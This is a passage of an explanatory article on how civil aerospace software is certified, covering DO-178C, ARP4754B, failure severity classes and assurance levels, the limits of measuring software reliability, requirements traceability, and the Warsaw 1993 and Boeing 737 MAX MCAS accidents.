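# Safety standards for aerospace software and the development of new flight components

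## How civil aircraft software comes to be approved

Airborne software is the code that runs in an aircraft's computers. It turns a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, meters fuel to the engines, draws the cockpit displays and warns of other traffic. Civil aviation authorities approve this code only as part of the product that carries it, usually through type certification, in which an authority examines the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller and issues a type certificate if the design meets the safety rules. The certificate covers only the design. Separate approvals cover the factory and each aircraft that leaves it.

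The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves civil aircraft designs in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. A company that wants a certificate, called the "applicant", first agrees with the authority on which rules apply to the design and how it will show that the design meets them. It then does the work and submits the evidence, and the authority decides whether to grant the certificate. Changes to an approved design, such as new displays in an old airliner, go through a smaller version of the same process. The maker of a single piece of equipment can also seek approval for it alone under a technical standard order, which is a minimum performance standard for one kind of equipment. Whoever installs the equipment must still show that it is safe in that particular aircraft.

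### Rules, means of compliance and industry standards

Section 1309 of the US rules for transport category airplanes (airliners and other large airplanes), amended by the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), covers nearly every system on board. It requires that any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. EASA has a counterpart under the same section number in CS-25, its certification specifications for large airplanes. The requirement does not specify how to write or test code.

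A means of compliance is a method that the authority accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. The FAA publishes such methods in advisory circulars, and EASA publishes them as "acceptable means of compliance". The FAA's circular for section 1309, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), is not legally binding, and an applicant may propose another method.

That freedom is limited. An applicant who chooses the method in the FAA's software circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), must follow it in all applicable respects. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the counterpart to the FAA circular, requires an applicant who uses another method to show an equivalent level of software safety and get approval for each product. The applicant therefore has to prove its method as well as its product, to an authority that already trusts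 a different method. Unsurprisingly, *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, calls DO-178C the de facto standard for software development.

DO-178C is an industry standard that neither the FAA nor EASA publishes. Committees of engineers, many from manufacturers and some from the two authorities, write such standards under three organizations. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes "aerospace recommended practices", hence the prefix ARP. RTCA, a US non-profit, publishes the DO series. EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment, publishes European equivalents with the prefix ED. None of the three can require anyone to follow its documents, which matter because the FAA and EASA name them as acceptable.

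### Why the standards look at how software is made

Engineers can measure how often mechanical and electronic parts wear out and break, and use those rates to calculate how often a system built from them will fail. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. *Introduction to DO-178C*, a guide by the tool vendor Rapita Systems, points out that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such mistakes.

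Simple systems can still be tested exhaustively. For systems that perform complex functions or depend heavily on one another, the FAA considers exhaustive testing either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states a system might enter, or impractical, because there would be too many tests. An advisory working group raised the concern in 1998 that methods suited to conventional systems might not give enough safety coverage for highly integrated, software-heavy ones.

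Regulators approve civil aircraft software through development assurance, which the FAA defines as all planned and systematic actions that substantiate, "to an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. According to EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), the concept entered the European airworthiness rules in 2003. The FAA associates "extremely improbable" with a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, but nobody knows how to measure such a probability for software. A team that meets every development assurance objective instead shows that it worked in a way that ought to catch mistakes, with more rigor where a failure would do more harm.

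### The main documents

Four standards carry most of the load for a new system.

| Subject | SAE or RTCA document | EUROCAE twin | Date of current edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and systems | ARP4754B | ED-79B | December 2023 |
| Safety assessment | ARP4761A | ED-135 | December 2023 |
| Software | DO-178C | ED-12C | December 2011 (ED-12C: January 2012) |
| Electronic hardware | DO-254 | ED-80 | April 2000 |

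Engineers use ARP4754B, the top-level document, to turn what an aircraft should do into requirements for its systems, and to check the finished systems against those requirements. Safety specialists work alongside them, using the methods in ARP4761A to find out what could fail and how badly. Below the system level, DO-178C covers software and DO-254 covers electronics. The scope statement of SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) leaves the details of software, electronic hardware and safety assessment to these other three documents, and refers readers to other documents for security and for computers that several aircraft functions share.

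SAE's committee wrote ARP4754B with large airplanes in mind, and EASA sorts products into three groups by how much development assurance they need. Large airplanes, large rotorcraft and turbine engines need full development assurance. Sailplanes and very light airplanes need none, though EASA wants an early discussion if such an aircraft has a novel critical system. Piston engines and some small air taxis fall in a middle group, for which EASA had not finished defining a standard when it issued the memorandum in December 2024. Even in a large airplane, a purely mechanical system does not need development assurance if engineers can verify it completely.

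### One component, from function to installed item

Detect-and-avoid takes over the job of a pilot looking out of the window. Torens and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, the CISPA research center and the air-taxi maker Volocopter, use it as a worked example, which shows how the documents connect.

Suppose a company proposes an air taxi that carries passengers over a city with no pilot on board, in airspace shared with other traffic. This proposal is the start of a concept of operation, which describes what the system is for, who uses it, and where and under what conditions it operates. The aircraft must stay clear of other aircraft, so engineers write requirements for that function under ARP4754B. Safety specialists use ARP4761A to assess what happens if the function is lost in flight or, worse, gives wrong guidance. The severity of the consequences determines an assurance level,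 from A for the most severe to E for none, and that level determines how rigorous all later work must be.

Next the engineers divide the function among parts of a system. Sensors locate the surrounding traffic. A processor combines the sensor data, raises alerts and computes a safe maneuver, which it sends to a remote pilot or directly to the flight controls. One sensor receives ADS-B, the radio broadcasts in which aircraft report their own positions. ADS-B is precise and widespread, but the quality of each report depends on the aircraft that sends it, and an attacker can fake one. RTCA therefore allows an automated system to maneuver only against tracks that the system has validated. Its performance standard for detect-and-avoid, DO-365, specifies a check against a second, active sensor. The two ranges must agree to within 0.25 nautical miles and the two altitudes to within 200 feet, and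 the system must repeat the validation every ten seconds.

The engineers then allocate those numbers to items, the lowest level to which they can assign a requirement. An item is a bounded set of either hardware or software elements that engineers treat as one unit. The metal box that a mechanic can install and remove is a piece of equipment, and it contains one or more items. In this example, the items might be a processing circuit and the program that compares the two sensors. Each item takes its assurance level from the function it serves. From this point, the programmers work under DO-178C and the circuit designers under DO-254.

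The team then tests progressively larger parts of the system: the program against its requirements, the program in its box, the box with its sensors, and finally the whole system in the aircraft. The safety specialists return to their first analysis and check that the finished design supports it. The authority can judge whether the aircraft meets the rule only once the item is installed in a specific aircraft.

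Validation and verification have different meanings in this process. Validation is checking that the requirements are correct and complete, for example whether 0.25 nautical miles is the right tolerance, and whether the requirements cover aircraft that report no altitude, for which the system may use only horizontal maneuvers. Verification is checking that the implementation meets its requirements, for example that the program refuses to validate a track when two sensor ranges differ by 0.3 nautical miles. A program can pass every verification test and still be dangerous, because any error in the requirements carries over into the tests.

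The program that compares the two sensors is also a runtime monitor, a component that observes a running system and reports when a stated property is violated. Here the property is that the two sensors agree. Other monitors watch a complicated function and trigger a switch to a simpler, trusted one when the aircraft gets into an unsafe situation.

The four standards in the table assume that people write software from requirements, but a learned component gets its behavior from training. Suppose the designers add a camera and a neural network to spot gliders that broadcast nothing. The network learns to tell a glider from a scrap of cloud by training on labeled images, without an engineer writing the rules, and the developers freeze it before installation. Regulators have put forward separate guidance for learned components.

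### From prescribed steps to objectives

The software standard took about thirty years to reach its present form. RTCA released the first DO-178 in 1982 as a set of prescribed steps that concentrated on documentation and testing. Later in the decade, DO-178A varied the amount of work with the criticality of the software, but by Rapita Systems' account it was still prescriptive. DO-178B, released in 1992, was a complete rewrite built around objectives, the things a developer must be able to show, and it left developers considerable choice in how to meet them. When a joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee began work on a successor in late 2004, some members wanted to require a safety case, an argument that the particular product is safe. According to AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?*, the committee decided against it because DO-178B had worked in practice and the members wanted certification to become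 neither harder nor easier. DO-178C, published in December 2011, therefore changed the core text only modestly. Most of the new material went into companion documents, one on trusting software tools and three on techniques that had matured since 1992: model-based development, object-oriented programming, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software.

### Which editions count today

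Both authorities recognized DO-178C and its companion documents in their 2017 publications, and they harmonized the two texts as far as they could. Older editions remain in use. A company with established DO-178B processes may use them for new software if, among other conditions, the processes have no known deficiencies and have already produced certified software at the same level or higher. Unmodified older software can keep its original approval if its service record is acceptable and its level is high enough, so a newly certified airliner may legitimately carry code developed to a standard from the 1980s. Under the FAA's conversion table, "Level 2" software approved under DO-178A is acceptable today for Level B, C or D, but not for Level A.

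US recognition of the current standard for developing aircraft and systems, ARP4754B, is less clear. The FAA's formal recognition is in *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), a circular that it still lists as active but that names the previous edition, ARP4754A. The newer circular on section 1309 cites ARP4754 without a revision letter and refers readers to the latest version. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) states, in an entry about failures on the flight deck, that the 2011 circular "addresses required aspects of ARP4754B". That looks like acceptance of the new edition, though such an entry is an unusual place for it.

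EASA has been more direct. Its December 2024 memorandum names ED-79B as the standard it currently recognizes as an acceptable means of compliance, though the first page cautions readers not to mistake such memoranda for formally adopted means of compliance. *ARP4754B Explained*, by Jama Software, which sells requirements-management tools, lists more specific European texts, including one from February 2025 that recognizes ED-79B for high-risk drones. An applicant for a large airplane would do well to agree early with the authority on which edition to use.

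The differences between the old edition and the new probably matter little. For functions at the top three assurance levels, EASA lists two gaps: the handling of derived requirements, which designers add without a direct source in a higher-level requirement, and the management of changes. The new edition, ED-79B, seems to have left some readers unsure, since EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) announced a clarification notice for the parts that people might misinterpret.

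### Spacecraft and drones

Spacecraft have no type certificate. NASA sets rules for the software it buys and builds, chiefly NPR 7150.2 for software engineering and NASA-STD-8739.8 for software assurance and safety. It sorts software into classes, with the strictest requirements for spacecraft that carry people. The European counterparts are ECSS-E-ST-40 for software engineering and ECSS-Q-ST-80 for software product assurance, from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which space agencies and industry run together. Project contracts make these standards binding, often with some tailoring. The ideas are similar to those in DO-178C, but the customer usually judges whether the software complies.

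European drone rules depend on the type of operation, which Torens and colleagues divide into three categories. The "open" category covers low-risk flights, generally within the operator's sight. In the "specific" category, the operator needs an authorization from the national authority, based on a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. This method combines the risk to people on the ground and the risk to other aircraft into a score from I to VI. The "certified" category covers the riskiest operations and requires a type certificate, much as for crewed aircraft. Under EASA's memorandum, drones with a score of I or II need no development assurance, those with a score of IV need some, and those with a score of V or VI need the full process. The requirements for the same drone can therefore be light over farmland but close to an airliner's over a crowded city.

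## How the severity of a failure sets the rigor of development

The safety assessment that sets a program's assurance level has three main steps. In the functional hazard assessment, specialists work out what could go wrong with each function and how bad the result would be. In the preliminary system safety assessment, they check whether a proposed design could keep those results rare enough. In the system safety assessment, they check whether the finished design does.

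### Functional hazard assessment

Specialists start with functions because they can assess them before anyone has chosen a computer or written any code. They consider loss and malfunction separately because the effects can differ greatly. An air taxi that detects the loss of its detect-and-avoid system can slow down and land, but one that acts on a false track may turn toward another aircraft. Complicated code can still have only a few types of failure. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. The system can raise false alerts, give misleading information or stop predicting.

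The specialists then put each failure condition into one of five classes. The classes and probabilities below come from the FAA's circular on section 1309, for airliners and other large airplanes. The matching software levels come from *DO-178C*, a conference presentation by Brosgol and Comar (2010).

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
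| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion ("extremely improbable") | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million ("extremely remote") | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries, or a significant increase in crew workload | About 1 in 100,000 ("remote") | C |
| Minor | Some discomfort, or a slight increase in crew workload | About 1 in 1,000 ("probable") | D |
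| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Classifying a failure's severity takes judgment. Bad weather can worsen a failure's effects, and a pilot who notices the failure can reduce them. The FAA lets applicants take credit for what the crew would do, but considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. Applicants instead have to show that a crew would recognize the failure and respond in time. That assumption proved wrong for MCAS, the flight-control function involved in two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Specialists also have to consider combinations of failures across systems, since several failures that are minor or major individually can be catastrophic together.

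### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted all system failures together to cause fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard on an airplane turned out to be impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

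The one-in-a-billion figure therefore comes from dividing a rough accident rate by a round-number guess. The FAA still uses it because airplanes designed this way have had an acceptable record, but the agency says the values are not accident-rate goals. A design must also meet the ban on catastrophic single failures, however unlikely the failure is. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

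### Checking the proposed design and the finished one

In the preliminary system safety assessment, engineers examine a proposed design for combinations of failures that could cause each failure condition. They often draw a fault tree, with the failure condition at the top and branches below showing which failures would have to occur together to cause it and which would be enough alone. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that engineers work down the tree to divide the allowed probability among the parts, and up the tree to combine the parts' failure rates and check that the total stays within the limit. Engineers also use a failure modes and effects analysis, which starts with a broken part and follows its effects upward.

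This step produces design requirements, such as a maximum failure rate for a power supply or a rule that two computers must not share a power supply. It also produces the assurance levels. In conventional systems, as Pai notes, only hardware receives a share of the failure probability, and software receives an assurance level instead.

The system safety assessment repeats the analysis on the design as built, with test results and better failure data. Component failure rates are rarely known precisely, so the FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of the one-in-a-billion target. An aircraft safety assessment then combines the results for all the systems.

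### How a level passes from function to item

An item normally has the same level as the function it serves. If several independent parts would all have to fail before the worst failure condition occurs, some of them may have a lower level. Jama Software reports that ARP4754B keeps the general principles for assigning levels but moves the detailed steps to ARP4761A. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008), a Boeing engineer's presentation to an FAA conference, describes the rules in the draft of ARP4754A, so an applicant would have to check them against the current text.

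Suppose the air taxi flies only where every other aircraft must carry a transponder, a radio device that replies when another system interrogates it. One channel of the air taxi's detect-and-avoid system finds traffic by radar, and the other by interrogating transponders. Each channel has its own computer and can command an avoiding turn alone. The specialists use the airliner scale and class a failure to command any avoiding turn as catastrophic. This failure requires both channels to miss the same aircraft.

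With a single channel, the system would need Level A. With two independent channels, the draft rules offer a choice:

- One channel has Level A. The other has the level that its own failure would call for, but no lower than C.
- Both channels have Level B, provided that neither could cause a catastrophe alone.

Either way, combining the channels into one system stays at Level A. For a hazardous failure condition, the same pattern applies one level down, so two independent channels could both be Level C. Designers can also lower a complicated function's level by pairing it with a simpler monitor.

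The draft does not allow a team to apply the rule twice, splitting each Level B channel into two Level C programs so that four Level C programs protect against a catastrophe. Beland jokingly calls such repeated splitting "DALgebra", after the abbreviation for design assurance level. However finely the team divides a Level A function, the parts must include at least one at Level A or two at Level B.

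The lower levels depend on two types of independence. Functional independence means the channels have different functions and requirements, so that one mistaken requirement does not affect both. Design independence means the channels have different designs, which protects against a shared coding mistake or a fault in a shared design tool. If both channels of the air taxi run the same code to calculate the turn, that code needs Level A. If two teams design the channels differently but work from the same requirements, the function stays at Level A and only the two programs can drop to Level B.

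### How a common cause defeats redundancy

Redundancy is powerful because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose each channel's hardware fails once in 100,000 hours. In a one-hour flight, the probability that both fail is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

ten times better than the target. Now suppose that one in every hundred of those failures comes from something that disables both channels, such as overheating in the bay where both computers sit. That shared cause has a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total is now slightly more than 10⁻⁷, a hundred times worse than the target, and making either computer more reliable in other respects would hardly change it.

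The multiplication also assumes that both channels were working at takeoff. A backup that failed last month without being detected offers no protection. One method the FAA accepts is to check each channel often enough that its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is at most one in a thousand. A channel that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

Engineers look for shared causes of failure in three ways. They examine each zone of the airplane for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They trace everything that each outside event, such as a fire, a burst tire or a bird strike, could disable at once. In a common mode analysis, they look for mistakes in specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance that could affect channels they had assumed to be independent.

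A mistake in a requirement is especially hard to catch. For example, the programs in both channels of the air taxi might use a maximum closing speed from the same early study and discard anything faster as noise. If a jet approached faster than that, both programs would discard it, as their requirements specify, and neither would command a turn.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports experiments in which programs written by separate teams were more reliable together than alone, but by much less than if their failures had been independent. Different teams make similar mistakes, and some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

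Regulators have disagreed about how much protection to require against shared errors. The Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft* records work by the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities between February 2022 and April 2025, after manufacturers complained of inconsistent criteria. A recurring dispute was whether a rigorous process makes shared errors unlikely enough, or whether the design must also be able to tolerate one. The most difficult cases involved fly-by-wire systems, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The authorities agreed on a framework that includes assessing how well a design tolerates a shared error, which suggests they do not consider a high assurance level sufficient for these systems.

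### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

It can seem odd to talk about a failure rate for software at all, because a program given the same input in the same state does the same thing every time. But inputs arrive unpredictably. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model a program that receives K inputs per hour and has a small probability p of failing on each. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then

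1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

So the program does have a failure rate, equal to Kp. The trouble is measuring it when it is very low.

Suppose a program runs for T hours without failing. If its true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of such a clean run is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this probability to 5 percent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T.

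A thousand hours without failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000 per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours without failure, or some 340,000 years. Ten copies running day and night would take about 34,000 years.

Butler and Finelli use a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and Butler and Finelli note that cost rarely allows more than ten copies. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program sees it run for any length of time without failing, the odds are even that it will run that long again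 without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing to give the program even odds of surviving the next billion hours.

Fixing errors as they appear does not make the approach workable. The errors that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli used failure data from six experimental programs to project how long it would take to reach their target by removing errors one at a time. Finding the last error that had to be removed would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

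Cheaper computing has since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment can detect every wrong output. The tests must also give a flight-control program the same mix of inputs it will receive in service, including conditions that nobody has thought of.

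### From a careful process to a safe product

Approval therefore relies on an argument about how the developers worked. The standards do not set it out in this form, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Software causes harm only through development mistakes. This is sound, since code does not wear out.
2. The specialists found every dangerous failure condition and classed it correctly. This depends on experience. If they class a condition too low, every program that serves the function gets too little scrutiny.
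3. The developers did the work that the level requires, and did it competently. An authority can check much of this by examining their records.
4. That work catches almost every mistake that could cause a serious failure. The evidence here is thin. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that there was still little hard evidence of how well recommended practices work.
5. Any mistakes that remain are rare enough, or the rest of the design contains them well enough, to meet the safety target. Nobody has shown that Level A work produces a failure rate of one in a billion. Beland lists improper links between probabilities and levels among the problems that the ARP4754A draft was meant to fix.

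A long run of successful projects would support the last two premises only modestly. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose n past projects all succeeded, meaning that each product really was as reliable as it needed to be. For someone with no other information, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 successes, that is about 98 percent. This would be excellent in most fields, but it leaves a 2 percent chance that the next product is not reliable enough.

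Brosgol and Comar quote Gérard Ladier of Airbus defending the process approach: "You can't deliver clean water in a dirty pipe". This is a good reason to reject software from a careless developer but a weaker reason to accept software from a careful one, because a careful developer can still start from faulty requirements.

The computer scientist John Rushby summed up the objection at a 2006 workshop, saying that since developers cannot demonstrate how well they have done, "we'll show how hard we've tried". Martyn Thomas, then at the software company Praxis, similarly told the committee writing DO-178C that a process is too weakly related to the properties of the resulting system to justify confidence in the system's safety. He wanted mathematical arguments about the delivered system.

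### What the service record can show

The committee based its claim that DO-178B worked in practice on the service record. As of 2010, according to Brosgol and Comar, no one had died in commercial aviation because of software certified to Level A. This record supports the claim because, if Level A work regularly let deadly mistakes through, years of airline service should have exposed some of them.

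But the record cannot establish that a new program will fail only once in a billion hours. If, for example, Level A programs had together controlled airplanes for 300 million hours without causing a death, the 3/T rule would put the plausible upper limit at one fatal failure per 100 million hours, ten times the target. Even a much longer record would give only the average rate for many old programs, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar a new program is to them.

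A record of deaths also omits some failures, because a pilot or a backup system may have caught them in time. The count depends on what qualifies as a software failure, since it may leave out a program that correctly carries out a dangerous requirement. The record also cannot separate the effect of the software standard from the effects of redundancy, pilot training and cautious design, because the same airplanes had all of them.

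Littlewood and Strigini suggest a better way to interpret evidence about process. Good practice aims to remove every error, so following it is evidence that a program may have no dangerous errors, but is weak evidence about the failure rate of a program that still has some. Over 100 million flight hours, roughly the lifetime of a fleet of 1,000 airliners, a program with a failure rate of one in a billion per hour has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once. A program that is 90 percent likely to have no dangerous errors has at most a 10 percent chance of failing dangerously, however long the fleet flies, although if it does have one it may fail repeatedly. That 90 percent confidence seems far easier to reach than 3 billion hours of testing. Justifying it would require data on how often Level A programs turn out to contain dangerous errors, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called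 the failure to document such results an important missed opportunity.

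## Keeping concept of operation, requirements, design and implementation coherent

To catch faulty requirements, somebody has to compare each one with what the aircraft is for, and ARP4754B gives developers a structure for that comparison. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, describe its purpose as keeping the concept of operation, requirements, design and implementation coherent. In practice this means four things:

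- Nothing from a higher level is missing below. Every need in the concept of operation leads to a requirement, every requirement to part of the design, and every part of the design to hardware or code.
- Nothing appears at a lower level without a reason. It either serves something above it, or the team has marked it as an addition and reviewed it for safety.
- The team has written down its assumptions, such as how quickly a pilot reacts, and has checked them.
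- When something changes, the team goes back to everything that depended on it.

### Down through the levels and back up

As in the detect-and-avoid example, requirements pass down from the aircraft to its systems and items, and engineers validate each set before building on it. Verification runs in the opposite order. The usual diagram of this process is a V, with requirements on the left arm and the matching tests on the right.

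Traceability connects the stages of the V-model through recorded links in both directions between requirements, design, code and tests. Engineers can follow the links down from a requirement to see what implements it and which tests check it. A requirement with no links below it has been forgotten. Following the links up from a piece of code shows why it exists. But a link records only that somebody connected two items. Validation has to establish whether the lower-level requirement is good enough to satisfy the higher-level one.

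Derived requirements come from design decisions and do not trace to a higher-level requirement. They are often numbers, such as a threshold, a delay, or a limit on how far something may move. The people who wrote the higher-level requirements did not consider them, so safety specialists have to check whether each one creates a new hazard or makes a known one worse.

### Ways to validate a requirement

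Developers have five main ways to check that a requirement is right:

- **Review.** Experienced engineers and pilots read the requirement and look for errors and omissions.
- **Analysis.** Engineers calculate whether the requirement would achieve its purpose, for example whether an airplane that met it could stop on a given runway.
- **Simulation.** They run a model of the system, often with pilots at the controls, through situations it will meet in service.
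- **Test.** They try out a prototype or an existing part. The aim at this stage is to learn whether the requirement makes sense, before anyone has a finished product to check against it.
- **Similarity.** They point to an earlier system with the same requirement and a good service record. The argument works only if the new system does the same job in the same conditions.

Teams need more of these methods at higher assurance levels. According to *Release of ARP4754B*, an article by the engineering consultancy DMD Solutions, the previous edition called for at least three methods at Level A: traceability, engineering review, and one of analysis, modeling or testing. The new edition keeps traceability and review as the primary methods and lets engineers choose the others more freely.

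### An example: braking only after landing

An airliner has three main ways to slow down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce their lift, which puts the airplane's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forward. The wheel brakes provide much of the remaining stopping force, but they need weight on the wheels so that the tires can grip the runway.

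Deploying spoilers or reversers in the air is dangerous. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. Designers therefore want software to keep both locked until the airplane has landed, which requires a definition of "landed". The table gives simplified requirements for this logic. The wording is illustrative, but the thresholds are those of the Airbus A320 in 1993.

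| Level | Requirement | Validation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Spoilers and reversers never deploy in flight. After landing, they deploy soon enough for the airplane to stop on the runway. | Compare with the runways, weather and landing techniques in the concept of operation | Landing trials |
| System | Reversers: the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each. Spoilers: the same, or the wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 72 knots. | Simulate landings in crosswinds, at high speed and on wet runways | Tests with real shock absorbers and sensors |
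| Item | The program unlocks each system only when its inputs meet the condition. | Review against the system requirement | Tests with combinations of inputs |

The 6,300 kg and 72 knot thresholds are derived requirements, and neither appears at the aircraft level. Higher thresholds protect better against deployment in flight but make the systems more likely to stay locked after a real landing. The second risk is easy to overlook because a locked spoiler looks like the safe state.

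### Warsaw, 1993

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment, killing one pilot and one passenger. The thresholds above come from the official Polish report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed.

Pilots who landed earlier had warned of windshear, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. As a weather front crossed the airport, the wind shifted behind the airplane, and at touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The right landing gear touched down 770 meters past the start of the runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds and 755 meters later.

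During those nine seconds the software treated the airplane as airborne. The left shock absorber carried too little weight to meet the first condition, and the second required wheels turning on both sides. The pilots selected full reverse thrust about five seconds before the left gear touched down, but nothing happened. They could not override the lock. After the left gear touched down, the spoilers took about two seconds to deploy fully and the reversers about five. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which the report describes inconsistently, and began to work about four seconds after the left gear touched down.

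The logic was partly circular because it required weight on the wheels before deploying the spoilers, which are meant to put weight there. The airplane was moving so fast that its wings were still supporting much of its weight.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay mattered. The airplane's average deceleration over the whole landing roll was about 2.1 m/s². From its speed v at any point, the distance it needs to stop at that rate a is

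v² / 2a.

At first contact, the aircraft was moving at 170 knots (87.5 m/s) and needed about 1,800 meters to stop, with 2,030 meters of runway left. When the left gear touched down, the aircraft had slowed to 154 knots (79.2 m/s) and needed about 1,500 meters, but only 1,275 remained. It left the runway at 72 knots. The margin at first contact was already thin because spoilers and reversers take a few seconds to deploy, and the wait for the left gear to touch down used up that margin.

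The software did what its requirements specified, so verification would not have revealed a fault. Validation of the system-level thresholds was the place to catch the problem. Pilots often land on one wheel first in a crosswind, and Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 extra knots in windshear. A simulation that combined the two on a wet runway should have exposed the long wait for the second landing gear. The manual was also inconsistent with the rest of the operation, because its landing-distance tables gave crews no way to calculate how much more runway the extra speed would require.

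The investigators nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the braking logic's design and the gap in the manual as factors that affected those decisions. The tailwind was well beyond the limit, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The engineers could reasonably have assumed that nobody would land in such a wind, but an assumption like that should be written down so that someone can ask what happens if it is wrong.

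### MCAS: a function that outgrew its safety assessment

The engines on the Boeing 737 MAX are larger than those on its predecessor, and they tended to pitch the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS read the angle of attack from a single sensor and, if it was too high, moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

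Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. According to the Indonesian final report, as quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight, this rating meant Boeing did not have to do a fault tree analysis or a failure modes and effects analysis for the condition. The rating also made reliance on a single sensor acceptable, because the outright ban on single points of failure applies only to catastrophic conditions.

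The rating depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists them. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the movement and counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately re-trim the airplane (reset the stabilizer to relieve the force on the control column), and follow the procedures they had memorized. Boeing used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing also followed guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds.

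Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by making the stabilizer move and watching what the pilots did. Its engineers did not simulate the broken sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots saw none of the other warnings that such a sensor would set off.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. All 189 people died. In March 2019, a similar sequence on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 killed 157.

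A different crew had flown the Lion Air airplane with the same fault the day before and survived. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, that crew had a third pilot in the cockpit and knew that mechanics had just replaced the sensor. The captain disconnected the stabilizer's electric motor only after MCAS had activated several times. The manuals and training did not mention MCAS. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

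The most detailed account of the certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions. Boeing had taken MCAS from a military tanker based on the 767 and at first intended it only for unusual maneuvers at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, in a new version that could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

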